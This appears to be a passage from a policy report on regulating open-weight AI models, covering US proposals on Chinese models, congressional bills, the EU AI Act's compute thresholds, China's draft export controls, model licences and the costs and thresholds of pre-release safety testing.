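The administration also considered banning Chinese open models. Nvidia and other companies objected. In late August, Hess reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* (2026) that a ban was still under consideration. By November officials had not restricted the models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A ban would have removed most of the open-weight models that Americans use on OpenRouter. Some customers would have switched to American open models, but others would have returned to a few closed suppliers.

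The Treasury and the White House science office have instead discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to disclose this on their websites. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen in its customer service agent. The aim is to discourage such use without new restrictions. In November, it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

Disclosure could help safety if it named the base model. Investigators who found a fault in Qwen would know which companies to warn, and researchers could see how many services share the same base. But the rule would have to define when a derivative stops being Chinese. The coding company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses. The country of origin also reveals little about a particular fault. A rule requiring companies to name the base model, wherever it came from,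 would be more informative and less likely to serve mainly as a trade barrier.

On September 1 a House subcommittee passed a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) adds that the bill would also publicise the risks of Chinese models.

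Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the government promise to pay tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. This could increase the number of strong developers. Because the government would pay only on delivery, it could require outside tests first. But the plan would also make those developers depend on the government's definition of a safe model.

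### State laws and bills in Congress

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on frontier models that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. California's law requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, but it doesn't stop them from publishing weights. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, developers must also publish a report on a frontier model's abilities, intended uses and catastrophic risk assessments before releasing it. These reports help outside reviewers, because the developers of many open models have published little about their own tests.

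Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three bills in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require safety plans and incident reports, and would let the government stop a model in an emergency, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

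The third bill, the FRONTIER Act, has changed since its introduction in July, but the original version shows how such a law might treat open weights. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, deployment or internal use for 45 days, or for 90 after a fuller finding. Such an order could stop a closed model or delay the release of an open one, but an order issued after the weights were published would bind only the developer.

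The bill counts help with a biological or cyber weapon as a catastrophic risk only if the help is "not otherwise publicly available". Under this marginal-risk test, once one open model offers a kind of help, the same help from later models might not count.

A law that requires permission to publish may also conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech. American courts have treated source code as a form of expression. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech too, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. Some features of the original FRONTIER Act would help, since its orders expire, the government has to justify them at a hearing, and the developer can go to court.

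### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It exempts open-source developers from only the first two duties. The summary is probably more useful to outsiders than the copyright policy, because they can learn so little about the training data from the weights. The exemption from documentation is harder to defend, since reviewers can't tell from the weights how the developer tested the model.

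European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 explain which models count as open-source under the EU AI Act. The developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let people use, modify and share the model without paying. A licence limited to research, or one with extra conditions for companies with many users, does not qualify. Developers don't have to publish the training data or code, so a model can be open-source under the Act without meeting the Open Source Initiative's definition.

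The excuse ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B used all its parameters for each of about 15.6 trillion training tokens, for a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well, but it used 37 billion parameters per token on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but only if it is aware of the model.

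Under the guidelines, people who modify a model normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original's training compute. Latxa and Meditron each used less than 3% as much text as Llama 2, so projects like these would be far below the limit. This protects the variety of fine-tuned models, but someone who uses a small fine-tune to remove all of a model's safeguards also takes on no new duty to test it.

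The EU AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, compared with $1 million in California and $1 million to $3 million in New York, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, though this would not affect copies of open weights that people already have.

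### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would restrict companies that deploy listed models abroad, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or an API. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for exporters of open-source technology. The newsletter ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

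The exemption for public models covers the Qwen and DeepSeek models already released, but not a new model before its release. If the final rules treat posting new weights on Hugging Face as an export, a Chinese developer might need permission first. Even a quick approval process would let officials hold back a particular model, perhaps because it is dangerous or because they want to keep it for Chinese companies.

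The effect abroad could be large, because Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models. If they published less, fewer strong base models would be available for fine-tuning, and the capability lag would probably grow. The process could also allow time for safety tests, though foreign reviewers would benefit only if the results were published.

Export controls on American open models would have similar problems. An earlier article in Just Security points out that developers would have to check who their customers are, so they couldn't let just anyone download the weights. The controls would also do little about misuse within the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping such controls and relying more on the companies that provide access to models. Those companies can stop abuse on their own servers, but not when people run their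 own copies of a model.

### What licences can do

A developer can set its own rules in a licence. The permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow nearly any use, including commercial use, as long as people keep the required notices. Reviewers can publish altered versions for others to check, and people who merge models under these licences don't have to reconcile conflicting terms.

Other licences add conditions for large companies. Meta's Llama licences required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Moonshot let anyone use Kimi K2, but products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. Such terms don't affect most people who make derivatives. Meta's clause kept its largest rivals from using Llama without permission, which might help smaller companies compete with them, though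 Meta was also one of the largest companies in the field.

Licence restrictions can affect any user, including safety researchers. Llama 2's licence prohibited people from using the model's output to improve other language models, which could stop a researcher from training an independent model on Llama's answers, even to make a better safety filter. Meta relaxed this rule in Llama 3.1. It later withheld the rights to Llama 4, which can process images, from people living in the EU and companies based there, though they could still download a copy that someone else had posted.

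Licences on model weights are hard to enforce. American courts have upheld open-source software licences under copyright law, but copyright normally requires a human author, and nobody wrote the weights by hand. If copyright doesn't cover them, the licence may be only a contract, which binds those who accepted it but not necessarily someone who gets the file from a third party. The developer also has to discover the breach, and the many derivatives on Hugging Face with altered licences suggest that few people are checking.

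Licence terms help settle who may profit from a model, but they do much less to prevent serious misuse. Large companies will usually obey them, because they have lawyers and something to lose. A clause forbidding cyberattacks will not deter someone who is planning one.

### What a test would cost

A law could require every developer to pay for an outside test before publishing weights, including an attempt to fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible. The specialists and the fine-tuning would cost much more than running the model. At list prices, ten attempts at AISI's network attack with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460. If the whole test cost $3 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, the burden would vary greatly between developers.

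| Who publishes | Yearly revenue or budget | One test as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A university group with a fine-tuned model | $50,000 | 6,000% |
| A company with Z.ai's 2025 revenue | $105 million | 2.9% |
| A company at the FRONTIER Act's top revenue threshold | $5 billion | 0.06% |

The university group would not publish, so a rule this broad would eliminate most derivatives. A compute threshold would exempt the group. At the price and efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $170 million, so a $3 million test would add less than 2% to the cost. But the threshold can also miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

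Thresholds based on money have a similar problem. The original FRONTIER Act applied continuous outside assessment only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fiftieth of the revenue threshold, yet a year later it published the most capable open model for hacking.

Delay may harm a small company more than the expense of the test does. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights about 41 days after Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 came out 32 days after that, so a 30-day wait could use up most of the time in which a new open model stands out. The delay does much less harm if the company has to hold back only the weights and can sell access through its own servers during the test. Moonshot and Z.ai both chose to sell access this way before releasing weights in the summer of 2026.

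A capability threshold is tied more directly to the danger, but someone has to choose the level. Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it runs its own code on a target in ExploitBench. Kimi K3 never managed this in July, so it would have stayed below the threshold, but GLM-5.3 would have crossed it in August. If the threshold had instead been Mythos Preview's 56 complete attacks in 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 would have stayed below it with 50, although the difference could easily be chance. A sensible threshold would therefore include a margin for error. It would also apply to the model after hostile fine-tuning.

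The threshold's effect also depends on whether it moves as models improve. If "state-of-the-art" means close to the best closed model, an open developer that is always four months behind may never need a test, however capable its models become. A fixed threshold would eventually cover that developer, but it would also cover more and more other models over time. Regulators would have to raise it when defences caught up, for example after software companies had fixed the flaws that such models could exploit.

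The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for compulsory tests by CAISI, under which developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, models could be released before testing was finished. Open weights cannot be recalled after release, so there is a good case for making the developer wait when early results are worrying, and for giving CAISI enough staff that it seldom misses the deadline.
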